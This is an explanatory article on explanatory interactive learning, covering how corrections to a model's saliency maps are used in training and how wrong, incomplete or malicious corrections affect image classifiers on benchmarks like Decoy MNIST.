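# What happens to a model when people's corrections to its explanations are wrong, incomplete or malicious

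## What does it mean to correct a model's explanation, and how can a correction be wrong?

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person sees a machine-learning model's prediction and an explanation of it, and can correct either one before the model trains further. The explanation is usually a map that highlights the parts of the input that influenced the prediction. The correction is usually a second map, on which the person marks parts that should, or should not, have influenced it. Researchers developed XIL to remove shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

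The standard example is a digit classifier that relies on a grey square in the corner of the image. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) took MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and put a 4×4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 0 had shade 255, every 3 had 180 and every 9 had 30. In the test images, the shade was random. On this dataset, called Decoy MNIST, their small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on the test images of ordinary MNIST. In one example, the network mistakes a 7 for a 3 because of the square.

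Better labels cannot fix this, because every training label in Decoy MNIST is already right. The network also classifies nearly all of the training images correctly, so a person who checked only its answers would find almost nothing to correct.

### The loop

Teso and Kersting (2019) named XIL and introduced its first method, CAIPI, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) divided the loop into four steps in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*: select, explain, obtain and revise.

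The loop first selects an image from a pool, either at random or because the model's prediction for it is uncertain. The model predicts a label, and an explanation algorithm draws the map. The person looks at both and returns a label and, if necessary, a correction. The model then trains again with this feedback included, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

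In Teso and Kersting's scheme, a person who finds both the model's prediction and its explanation right does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and can leave the explanation alone. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, as when the model recognises a 3 by its grey square, the person corrects the explanation.

Most published experiments simplify this considerably. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, a program given the squares' locations produced the masks instead of a person. A mask is a correction written as one number per pixel, and in their standard runs every training image had one from the start. Without the interaction, this is right-for-the-right-reasons training, in which an added loss makes the explanations agree with a given set of markings.

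### Three ways to draw the map

Input gradients are the simplest kind of explanation. They are the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each pixel's value, so a large gradient means that a small change to the pixel would have a large effect on the output. Input gradients take little compute and accurately describe the model's local behavior, but Ross and colleagues point out that they can shrink to zero when an image lies far from the boundary between two classes, even for pixels that matter.

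GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse map of where some visual pattern occurs. It computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to each channel and averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image, which makes the edges of highlighted regions imprecise.

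LIME explains a prediction without access to the model's internals. It randomly switches components of the input on and off, such as patches of an image or words in a text, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same image can produce different explanations. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times per prediction and kept the components that came up most often.

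Friedrich and colleagues use "IG" to mean input gradients. Elsewhere it often means integrated gradients, a different technique that *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists separately.

### How a correction enters training

Most methods put the correction into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The general form is

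$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(X),y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X),M)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $X$ the inputs, $y$ the labels and $M$ the masks. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second measures how far the explanations are from what the masks ask for, and the explanation weight $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

Penalty methods punish the model for relying on features marked irrelevant. In the version of Ross and colleagues,

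$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{n,d} M_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2},\qquad g_{nd}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log\hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Here $n$ indexes the images, $d$ the pixels and $k$ the classes, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for image $n$. The input gradient $g_{nd}$ is the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, with respect to pixel $d$. A pixel adds its squared gradient to the loss where the mask is 1 and adds nothing where it is 0. Training can reduce this term only by making the output less sensitive to the pixels marked 1. A mask of all zeros therefore has no effect, while a mask of all ones makes the model less sensitive to its whole input.

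Ross and colleagues penalised the use of marked pixels rather than removing them, because masks may be imprecise even when people draw them. They also could not choose $\lambda$ by the usual method of testing values on held-out data, since a model that relied on the shortcut would score well on any held-out data that contained it. They recommend raising $\lambda$ until the formula's two terms are of similar size, which meant 1,000 in most of their experiments. Values ten times higher or lower made little difference. If $\lambda$ is far too high, the prediction loss has almost no effect and the model guesses at random.

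Reward methods work the other way round and push the explanation towards features marked relevant. The best known is HINT, which Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, designed for models that answer questions about pictures. Their markings came from people who saw a question and a blurred picture, and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The loss compares regions of the picture in pairs:

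$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\left|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\right|+\lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The number $\alpha^r$ is the gradient-based importance of region $r$ for the right answer, and $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs that the network ranks in the opposite order from the people. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the corrections count for less.

Friedrich and colleagues used a simpler HINT, with $\lambda$ back on the explanation side:

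$$L_{\text{exp}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}_\theta(X_n))-M_n\right)^2$$

A 1 in this mask marks the digit, whereas a 1 in a penalty mask marks the square. The zeros matter too, because any highlighting outside the marked region adds to the squared error. If someone marks only half of a digit, the formula pushes the map away from the other half. A penalty method does not penalize highlighting on unmarked pixels.

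Counterexample methods leave the loss as it is and change the data. CAIPI first collects the components that the explanation highlights and the person rejects:

$$C=\{j:|w_j|>0\ \text{and the person believes component } j \text{ irrelevant}\}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$ in the LIME explanation. For every $j$ in $C$ it makes $c$ copies of the input and alters that component in each, by randomising it, by setting it to some other value, or by borrowing the value from another example of the same class. The label stays the same. The $c\,|C|$ copies then join the training set. A 3 whose square takes many different shades, always with the label 3, leaves the model little to gain from the shade. On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes instead of digits), Teso and Kersting raised test accuracy from 48% to 82% with one altered copy per training image and to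 86% with five. Those corrections were all correct.

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods built from these parts, and their abbreviations recur throughout the literature.

| Method | Explanation used in the benchmark | Effect of marking a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | input gradients | penalises reliance on it |
| RRR-G | GradCAM | penalises reliance on it |
| RBR | influence functions, which track how changes to a training example would change the model | penalises reliance on it |
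| CDEP | contextual decomposition, which separates a region's contribution to the output from the rest | penalises reliance on it |
| HINT | GradCAM | rewards reliance on it |
| CE (counterexamples) | LIME | randomises it in an added copy |

The explanation losses differ so much in size that values of $\lambda$ can't be compared across methods. On Decoy MNIST, the benchmark used 1 for RRR-G, 10 for RRR and 1,000,000 for CDEP. Friedrich and colleagues chose the values that gave the best test accuracy, but someone with a real shortcut problem usually has no shortcut-free test set to tune on.

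### Five ways to get it wrong

Early work mostly assumed that people's corrections were accurate and complete. Teso and Kersting simulated an annotator who gave such corrections, but acknowledged in a footnote that real ones may be incomplete or noisy. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, did the same in their simulated tests, named faithful feedback as an assumption of XIL, and called for research on wrong feedback and deliberate attacks. Teso and colleagues expect noise in corrections to have a "manifold" impact, because an explanation can carry much more information than a label. In Decoy MNIST, for example, choosing a label means picking one of ten digits, while drawing a mask means making 784 separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each pixel.

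For example, a model trained with a penalty method might have a training image of a 3 with a grey square in the top right corner. The correct mask for that image has a 1 on each of the square's 16 pixels and a 0 on the other 768.

An empty correction is a mask of all zeros, given when the person saw nothing wrong or never looked. Under the penalty formula, the model then trains on that image as it would without XIL. Empty masks are therefore also a useful check on an implementation, because any large change in accuracy must come from something other than the feedback.

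An incomplete correction marks only part of what it should. Friedrich and colleagues marked half of the square, or 8 of its 16 pixels. They describe this as the top half in their main text but as the lower half in their supplement. For HINT, the equivalent is marking half of the digit.

An arbitrary correction marks pixels unrelated to either the digit or the square, so in principle it should neither help nor hurt. In the benchmark, it is a 5×3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows. At 15 pixels, it is almost exactly as large as the correct mask.

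A mistaken correction is worse, because it gets the evidence backwards. The person marks the strokes of the 3 as irrelevant or, with a reward method, marks the square as relevant. Confusion about what a 1 stands for could cause this. Such confusion is plausible, since Schramowski and colleagues say their mask indicates the relevant features, then give a formula that penalises gradients inside it. Ignorance could also cause the mistake, since, as they note, even scientific experts do not always know the reasons for a prediction.

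The penalty formula treats a mistaken mask the same way as a correct one, as an experiment by Ross and colleagues illustrates. They made 5×5 colour images that two rules classify equally well, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Without corrections, the network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule, even though the corners were valid evidence. Until the training set passed a certain size, the network with penalised corners was also less accurate than the one without corrections. The researchers' mask was not a mistake, but an annotator who wrongly distrusted the corners would have drawn the same one.

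A malicious correction may mark the same pixels as a mistaken one, but somebody chose them to damage or steer the model, and that person can choose the images as well. For example, an attacker might mark the square as relevant only on 3s, hoping that pasting a square of that shade into any picture will later make the model label it a 3. This example is hypothetical, but Teso and Kersting showed, with similar colour images, that corrections can pull a classifier towards whichever of two rules the person giving them prefers. This worked for a linear classifier that favours sparse rules and hardly at all for one that does not, so how far corrections can steer a model depends on the model as well as on the masks.

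The benchmark covers empty, incomplete and arbitrary masks, and neither of the two harmful classes.

Careful people can also give bad corrections when the explanation misleads them. Teso and colleagues note that an unfaithful explanation may show a fault that the model doesn't have, and correcting that fault teaches the model nothing useful. An explanation can also hide a real fault. In a Decoy MNIST example from Friedrich and colleagues, the GradCAM map of the uncorrected model shows no sign of the decoy square, though the test scores make clear that the model relies on it. An honest annotator looking at that map would presumably submit an empty correction.

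### Measuring the damage

The obvious measure of a correction's effect is the model's accuracy compared with that of the uncorrected model, which is the same model trained on labels alone. The comparison needs both an ordinary test set, where the shortcut still predicts the label, and a shifted one, such as the test set in Decoy MNIST, where it no longer does.

An experiment on sugar beet shows that a correction can lower test accuracy even as it makes a model less dependent on a shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to tell infected leaves from healthy ones in hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a normal photograph. The uncorrected network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), largely by using the nutrient jelly under the infected leaves. When the researchers added a penalty for using the background, accuracy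 fell to 95%. They then overwrote the background of the test images with an average colour taken from whole training images. The uncorrected network dropped to 50%, which is chance level, while the corrected one scored 82%. With an average taken only from the background, the gap was smaller, with the uncorrected network at 81% and the corrected one at 87%. Ordinary test data can also make a bad correction look good, since a model that keeps its shortcut loses no accuracy on that data.

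The other measure looks at the explanations. Friedrich and colleagues define the wrong-reason score (WR) as

$$WR(X,M)=\frac{\text{sum}\left(b_\alpha(\text{norm}^+(\text{expl}_\theta(X)))\circ M\right)}{\text{sum}(M)}$$

The inner function sets negative values in the map to 0 and scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. Then $b_\alpha$ turns each pixel into a 1 if it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ and into a 0 otherwise. The threshold can be the average pixel value over all the test maps. Multiplying the result pixel by pixel with $M$, written $\circ$, sets every pixel outside the known shortcut region to 0. If 4 of the square's 16 pixels pass the threshold, WR is 0.25, or 25%. Because $M$ is the true shortcut region rather than the region the annotator marked, WR can still reveal an incomplete correction.

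A low WR shows only that one explainer highlights little of one known region. One reason not to read more into it is that the score depends heavily on the explainer. On Decoy MNIST, RRR reduced WR from 23.1% to 0.0% when the researchers measured it with input gradients. For the same models, GradCAM gave 13.3% and LIME gave 32.1%. Some of the drop to 0.0% reflects testing RRR on the same quantity it penalises.

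The other reason is that a model can switch from one shortcut to another, and WR measures only the region in $M$. Friedrich and colleagues also tried RRR on photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches beside the lesion. WR under input gradients fell from 33.2% to 16.6%, but accuracy on a test set without the patches did not improve, going from 88.4% to 88.1%. The corrected model's maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, a suspected shortcut that nobody had marked.

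A high WR can also mislead. HINT raised accuracy on the shifted test set of Decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 96.6%, so it had evidently removed most of the model's dependence on the square. Yet over the same training, the model's WR under GradCAM, the explainer that HINT uses, rose from 38.7% to 46.8%.

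## How does a wrong correction change what the model learns?

The loss has no term that compares a mask with the truth, so the damage from a wrong mask depends on which family of methods uses it, how large λ is, and what else in the data predicts the label.

### Penalties on true evidence

A penalty increases the loss when the model uses the marked pixels, but the model still has to fit the training labels. Training therefore moves it towards whatever unmarked feature best fits those labels.

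The 5×5 colour images of Ross and colleagues show this movement clearly because only two rules work on them, one using the corners and the other the top row. As the researchers raised λ, or marked the corners on more images, the network's largest gradients moved from the corners to the top row. These two areas' shares of the large gradients almost always added up to 1, so the network hardly relied on other pixels. Over a wide range of settings, it used both rules. When the researchers penalised both, it did no better than random guessing, though they had to raise λ so far that the penalty alone might explain this.

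The switch usually required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 masks were enough. Oversampling masked images is a sensible way to use scarce masks, but it presumably also increases the effect of wrong ones.

The second rule in that dataset was as valid as the first, whereas in Decoy MNIST the alternative to the digit is the grey square. One experiment by Ross and colleagues comes close to showing a model return to the square. Their procedure makes masks without human knowledge. It trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains a new model with those pixels penalised, and repeats, adding new marks to the old ones. One round brought accuracy on the shifted test set back to the level of ordinary MNIST. Later rounds also marked pixels that the improved model was using, and by the last round the model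 had in some cases gone back to the squares, even though the earlier marks still applied. The penalty formula predicts this result, but it was observed incidentally and not in a controlled test of wrong masks.

A model can also switch to a shortcut that nobody marked, as seemed to happen with the skin-lesion photographs. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla name this as a key limitation of their own penalty method in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025). *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising wrong reasons has only a limited advantage over training on labels alone, because it does not necessarily teach the right reasons. That seems too pessimistic for Decoy MNIST, where a model that can't use the square has little left to use except the digit, but it is a fair worry for photographs, which contain many more things that might predict a label.

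Ghitu and colleagues also tested faulty masks. Their method penalises the largest gradient on the marked pixels anywhere in a small neighbourhood of each training image, instead of only at the image itself. They corrupted the masks in four ways on Decoy MNIST and on a similar set of skin images with a coloured patch in one corner. They then measured accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, and shrinking them did very little. Shifting them slightly or moving them elsewhere fell in between, and did more harm on the skin images, where the masks are large.

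An enlarged mask still covers the whole shortcut, so the harm probably comes from the true evidence it also covers, as the researchers conclude. Marking too much was worse than marking too little, at least for this method.

### Rewards for a shortcut

If an annotator using a reward method marks the grey square as relevant, the loss in the squared-error version of HINT pushes the explanation up on the square and down everywhere else, including on the digit. One wrong mask therefore strengthens the shortcut and suppresses the evidence. The prediction loss does little to counteract this, because the square predicts the training labels. A wrong penalty on the digit would conflict more with the prediction loss, because the model would have to rely less on a useful feature.

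The original HINT of Selvaraju and colleagues should behave a little differently because it compares regions in pairs. Once the square outranks the digit, that pair drops out of the loss and no longer affects training. Both predictions come from the formulas, not from experiments.

Even correct rewards may leave a shortcut in place. On the decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, HINT with correct masks scored 58.2% on the shifted test set, compared with 58.3% for the uncorrected model. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the decoy square. Ross and colleagues had avoided rewards because the gradient should often be small even on relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. So even when a person marks the right region, the method can train the model to rely on it too much or too little.

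Researchers disagree about whether people make more mistakes in masks that mark right reasons or in masks that mark wrong ones. Friedrich and colleagues think people find it harder to state the right reason than a wrong one. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that wrong reasons are harder to state, because listing them means anticipating every way a model might fail.

### Counterexamples that erase the evidence

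A counterexample method puts the annotator's error into the training data. If the annotator marks the strokes of a 3 as irrelevant, the method adds copies that replace the strokes with random values but keep the label 3 and the matching grey square. In those copies, only the square predicts the label.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a paper on texts that people edit to change the label, analyses a similar error in a linear model. When the causal features contain noise, the model gives weight to non-causal features that it would otherwise ignore. It relies more on the causal features when the noise is in the non-causal ones. An experiment tested the second case by replacing words outside the passages that people had highlighted as reasons. Accuracy fell by about 10% on data like the training data and rose by 1.5% on data from elsewhere.

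An incomplete counterexample leaves part of the shortcut usable. If the counterexample randomises only half of the grey square, the other half keeps the shade that matches the label, and the unaltered original stays in the training set. A model that relies on the unchanged half can still fit every training image. Friedrich and colleagues use this to explain why counterexamples worked poorly when corrections were incomplete.

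An incomplete edit that changes the label hides true evidence from the model, unlike half-randomising the square, which preserves a shortcut. If someone changes one piece of true evidence and leaves another alone, the second piece appears in both versions of the text, once with each label, so it looks useless for predicting the label. *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) argues that language models trained on such pairs come to ignore the causal features that nobody edited.

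Adding noise can also fail when every mask is correct. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) consider a linear regression with D irrelevant features that all equal the answer, and one relevant feature with noise of variance 1/K. After training with independent noise on the irrelevant features, those features still have a combined weight of D/(D + K), because the noise averages out across them. The grey square has 16 pixels, so with D = 16 and K = 4 the combined weight is 80%. By the same reasoning, noise wrongly added to a large, redundant patch of true evidence might do less damage than expected. None of this applies when random values replace the pixels, because nothing of the original values is left to average.

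### A worked example

A model with only two features is small enough to solve exactly. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a linear model for a similar purpose, with robust and spurious Gaussian features, and least squares puts weight on the spurious ones. The numbers in the example below were calculated for this reference and don't come from a published experiment.

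Let y be a number with mean 0 and variance 1. The true evidence is x₁ = y + noise of variance 0.25, and the shortcut is x₂ = y + noise of variance 0.04, with the two noises independent of each other and of y. The shortcut is the better predictor in training, as it often is in practice. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its input gradient for each feature is simply that feature's weight. A gradient penalty then gives the loss

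$$E(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2+\lambda\,(m_1w_1^2+m_2w_2^2)$$

where $m_d$ is the share of masks that mark feature $d$ as irrelevant. If each mask marks one feature and 10% of the masks mark the wrong one, then m₁ = 0.1 and m₂ = 0.9.

Writing $\sigma_d^2$ for the noise variance of feature $d$ and multiplying out the expectation turns the loss into

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+(\sigma_1^2+\lambda m_1)\,w_1^2+(\sigma_2^2+\lambda m_2)\,w_2^2$$

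Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

$$(\sigma_d^2+\lambda m_d)\,w_d=1-w_1-w_2$$

The right-hand side is the same for both features, so each weight is proportional to $p_d = 1/(\sigma_d^2+\lambda m_d)$. Adding the two equations and solving for the sum of the weights gives

$$w_d=\frac{p_d}{1+p_1+p_2}$$

In the formula, λm_d is added to the noise variance, so marking a feature has exactly the same effect here as adding noise of variance λm_d to it while keeping the answers unchanged. For a linear model, a gradient penalty is therefore equivalent to a counterexample method that adds noise to every input, and a wrong mask has the same effect in both.

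In the shifted test, x₂ has the same variance as before, 1.04, but is independent of y. The two squared errors are

$$\text{ordinary}=(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+0.04\,w_2^2$$

$$\text{shifted}=(1-w_1)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+1.04\,w_2^2$$

With λ = 10, the results are as follows.

| Masks | Weight on evidence | Weight on shortcut | Ordinary error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 1.48 |
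| All correct | 0.784 | 0.020 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
| All on the true evidence | 0.004 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 1.95 |
| 10% wrong | 0.419 | 0.058 | 0.318 | 0.39 |
| Half wrong | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.524 | 0.77 |

With correct masks, the model reaches an error of 0.20 on shifted data, the lowest any linear model can achieve using the true evidence alone. When the masks wrongly cover the true evidence, the model removes the little weight it gave that evidence and puts nearly all its weight on the shortcut.

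When one mask in ten is wrong, the shifted error almost doubles, from 0.20 to 0.39, because λ multiplies the wrong masks as well as the right ones. At λ = 10, the 10% of masks that mark x₁, the good evidence, add 1 to its noise variance of 0.25, which has the same effect as making it five times as noisy. Losing a tenth of the masks on x₂ hardly matters, since the rest still add 9 to its noise variance.

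The comparison depends heavily on λ. If all the masks are correct, values of 1, 10 and 100 give shifted errors of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, so a large λ looks harmless. With 10% of the masks wrong, the same values give 0.31, 0.39 and 0.83, and the best choice is about 2.3, with an error of 0.28. Someone who tuned λ on a carefully checked batch of masks could easily choose a value far too high for later batches that are checked less carefully.

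Friedrich and colleagues call λ, the weight that loss-based methods give to corrections, arguably the most crucial parameter of those methods. They picked one value per method and dataset from a range of 0.01 to 1,000,000 and used it in all their experiments. They presumably chose these values using correct masks, so their results for faulty masks describe methods that weight corrections about as heavily as a perfect annotator's would deserve.

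In the last row of the table, half the masks are wrong, so they contain no information about which feature is the shortcut, yet the shifted error falls from 1.48 to 0.77. Training now penalizes both features heavily. The weight on the shortcut drops from 0.833 to 0.143, while the weight on the evidence was already small and barely changes. The model therefore makes smaller predictions, which do less harm when the shortcut fails.

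A lower error than the uncorrected model's on shifted data doesn't prove that the masks marked the right thing. In this example, the uncorrected model has an error of 1.48, while a model that ignored its input and always predicted 0 would have an error of 1. Training with masks remains better than training without them until about 97% of the masks are wrong.

### What ordinary validation data hides

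A practitioner who compared the first three rows on ordinary validation data would choose badly, because the shortcut still works in that data. The model with every mask wrongly placed on the true evidence has an error of 0.038 there, about a fifth of the 0.192 error of the model with every mask correct.

The ranking does not depend on which feature is genuine. Masking one feature leaves the model with the other, so the ordinary error mostly measures how well the remaining feature predicts y in training. If the shortcut is the better predictor, removing it raises the error more. If the true evidence had been less noisy than the shortcut, ordinary data would have favoured the correct masks, but the uncorrected model would then have relied mainly on the evidence anyway.

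Ross and colleagues warn against choosing λ on ordinary data, and the example shows why. The uncorrected model minimises the ordinary error by construction, so a search over λ on enough ordinary data would always return 0, whatever the masks marked.

Part of this problem appears in neural networks, where correct masks can lower accuracy. Heo and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to a subset of Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. Average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%, while a score that compares the model's sensitivity to noise in the relevant and irrelevant regions improved from 47.9 to 52.5. A practitioner who judged the masks by accuracy alone would have discarded them. The experiment included no wrong masks, so it does not show whether those would have led to higher accuracy.

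Researchers can often avoid the difficulty because they know the shortcut. In their version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images in which the decoy matched a random incorrect label. Relying on an annotator's masks instead is risky. One could overwrite the marked pixels in the validation images and check that accuracy doesn't fall, much as researchers did with the backgrounds of the sugar beet images. But if the masks wrongly marked the digit, the test would overwrite it, and a model that relied entirely on the grey square would pass.

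### Where the linear model stops being a guide

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so if a penalty removes a feature's weight, that feature no longer affects any prediction. A deep network can have a zero gradient with respect to the marked feature at every training image and still respond to that feature elsewhere. Heo and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network on two-dimensional data. The penalty made the decision boundary locally insensitive to the irrelevant coordinate at each training point, but the boundary curved between the points, so changing that coordinate could still change the prediction. Strong weight decay, which pushes all the network's parameters towards zero, straightened the boundary.

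When a wrong mask penalizes true evidence, it may suppress that evidence only near the images that carry such masks, and the network may still use it elsewhere. The linear model can't represent this because it averages all the masks into one number per feature. It also can't represent an annotator who marks the evidence wrongly on one kind of image and correctly on the rest.

Weight decay shrinks a model's reliance on evidence as well as on shortcuts, because it doesn't distinguish between them. Heo and colleagues measured gradients on their Decoy MNIST images, each of which had the decoy in one half and the digit in the other. With correct masks, the penalty made the gradients on the decoy tiny, but those on the digit were typically only about four times as large. A method that trained the network to withstand worst-case changes to the marked pixels left much larger gradients on the decoy,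 but those on the digit were about twenty times as large as those on the decoy. Ghitu and colleagues found that, on photographs of skin lesions, the model trained with the gradient penalty had become insensitive to both marked and unmarked regions. So the general shrinkage behind the half-wrong row also happens in deep networks, where even correct masks can cause it.

Linear models also have a single best solution for each λ, which training can find reliably. With networks, training may not find the best solution. Friedrich and colleagues report that large values of λ made training unstable and that some runs collapsed to random guessing, particularly with RBR, HINT and CDEP. They capped the explanation loss to prevent this, mainly for RBR and RRR-G. A drop in accuracy after a bad correction may therefore come from a failed training run rather than a change in which features the model relies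 on.

The linear model clearly mispredicts the effect of at least one kind of error, the incomplete mask. Suppose the grey square consists of two identical halves and the annotator marks only one. A linear model can move all its weight from the marked half to the unmarked half without changing its predictions, so the incomplete mask has no effect and the shifted error stays at 1.48. In the benchmark of Friedrich and colleagues, however, half-marked squares worked almost as well as fully marked ones for most of the penalty methods. A likely reason is that their image network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so making it less sensitive to one half of a square also makes it less sensitive to the other.

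## What happened when researchers gave image classifiers arbitrary and incomplete corrections?

The half-marked squares come from a 2022 benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, who gave six methods faulty masks and measured the effect on test accuracy. It still appears to be the broadest such comparison on image classifiers. Four of the methods (RRR, RRR-G, RBR and CDEP) penalise the model for relying on marked pixels, HINT rewards it for relying on them, and CE, the counterexample method, adds copies of training images with those pixels randomised.

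### The benchmark

The researchers ran every method five times on each of two datasets, Decoy MNIST and the decoy version of Fashion-MNIST. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and trained for 50 epochs on 60,000 images. On the 10,000 test images, where the square's shade is random, the uncorrected model scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothes. The same network scored 98.8% and 89.1% on versions of the data without squares, which left room for a gain of about 20 points on digits and 31 on clothes.

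Each run used only one kind of mask: correct, incomplete (half of the square or, for HINT, half of the digit or garment), arbitrary (the small rectangle in the top or bottom rows) or empty.

The tables give the change in test accuracy from the uncorrected model, in percentage points, with the standard deviations from the paper's supplement.

| Digits (uncorrected: 78.9%) | Arbitrary | Empty | Incomplete | Correct |
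|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 | +19.6 ± 1.4 | +19.9 ± 1.2 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 | +9.5 ± 7.0 | +18.5 ± 1.8 |
| RBR | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 | +17.2 ± 1.8 | +20.2 ± 1.2 |
| CDEP | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 | +17.9 ± 1.4 | +18.2 ± 1.8 |
| HINT | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 | +17.7 ± 1.6 | +17.7 ± 1.5 |
| CE | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +20.0 ± 1.3 |

| Clothes (uncorrected: 58.3%) | Arbitrary | Empty | Incomplete | Correct |
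|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +1.4 ± 4.4 | +1.3 ± 3.9 | +24.2 ± 4.0 | +31.1 ± 2.9 |
| RRR-G | +7.9 ± 4.4 | +0.5 ± 4.0 | +12.4 ± 5.1 | +20.3 ± 4.2 |
| RBR | −37.3 ± 24.5 | +1.4 ± 3.9 | +16.0 ± 4.0 | +29.3 ± 3.3 |
| CDEP | +12.2 ± 4.8 | +6.0 ± 8.7 | +16.8 ± 7.2 | +18.4 ± 2.6 |
| HINT | −3.2 ± 18.2 | −2.3 ± 4.7 | +21.0 ± 4.4 | −0.1 ± 4.8 |
| CE | −1.2 ± 3.9 | −0.4 ± 3.1 | +3.4 ± 3.9 | +29.4 ± 3.3 |

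In ten of the twelve entries for correct masks, the number after the ± sign is exactly the corrected model's standard deviation plus the uncorrected model's. Adding them overstates how much the difference between two independent sets of runs varies. Subtracting the uncorrected model's standard deviation, which is 1.1 on digits and 2.5 on clothes, gives the corrected model's own.

With an empty mask, RRR has the same loss as ordinary training, yet it scored 1.0 point higher on digits and 1.3 points higher on clothes. These differences are noise, so changes of a point or two in these tables mean very little.

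### Arbitrary masks

Arbitrary masks should leave a sound method's accuracy roughly unchanged. This held for both CE and RRR on both datasets, although RRR's runs on digits varied more with arbitrary masks than with empty ones.

CDEP gained 17.8 points on digits with arbitrary masks, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct ones. Friedrich and colleagues read this as a failed sanity check. If a method improves the model wherever the person points, the improvement can't come from what the person knows. A test with correct masks alone would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the person's feedback.

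The researchers also report that CDEP improved the model even with empty masks, but the evidence for this is weaker, because gains of 3.5 ± 4.5 and 6.0 ± 8.7 points could easily be noise. The much clearer gap between empty and arbitrary masks on digits suggests that CDEP needs some marked region, even one unrelated to the shortcut. On clothes, the location did seem to matter a little, since correct masks gained 6.2 points more than arbitrary ones.

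RRR-G also gained 7.9 points on clothes with arbitrary masks, about two fifths of its gain with correct ones. The researchers single out only CDEP and RBR, but RRR-G's gain also looks too large to be noise. On digits, however, RRR-G lost 4.2 points with arbitrary masks, so such masks don't consistently improve it.

RBR had the worst results in the benchmark, losing 22.1 points on digits and 37.3 on clothes. The researchers presume that arbitrary masks made training collapse, leaving the model to guess at random. The huge standard deviations are consistent with that explanation, and a calculation made for this reference supports it.

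On digits, RBR with arbitrary masks averaged 56.8% over five runs, with a spread of about 38.5 points. If two runs fell to 10%, the score for guessing among ten classes, and the other three each scored 88.0%, the mean would be 56.8% and the standard deviation 38.2. On clothes, the mean was 21.0% and the spread about 22.0. Four runs at 10% and one at 65% would give that mean and a standard deviation of 22.0.

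The individual scores may have differed somewhat from these, but it is hard to get such spreads without several runs near chance. In this reconstruction, the runs that weren't near chance beat the uncorrected model, so probably no single run lost the average of 22 points. Arbitrary masks seem to have broken training in about six runs out of ten and done no harm in the rest, rather than gradually teaching RBR the wrong thing.

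RBR is fragile even when the masks are correct. In another experiment, the researchers trained the network without corrections for 50 epochs and then introduced correct ones. RRR's accuracy dropped sharply but recovered. Of the other methods, only RBR and CDEP failed to recover. But RBR was stable when it used correct, incomplete or empty masks from the start, so the arbitrary masks did affect the result. It is unclear why they would trigger a collapse.

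The arbitrary mask is also not equally neutral for all images. On digits, the rectangle lies on the black margin that surrounds nearly every MNIST image, so a penalty method learns to ignore pixels that carry no information anyway. Clothes often fill the frame from top to bottom, so if the researchers used the same rectangle on clothes, some masks probably covered part of a garment, which is real evidence of the image's class.

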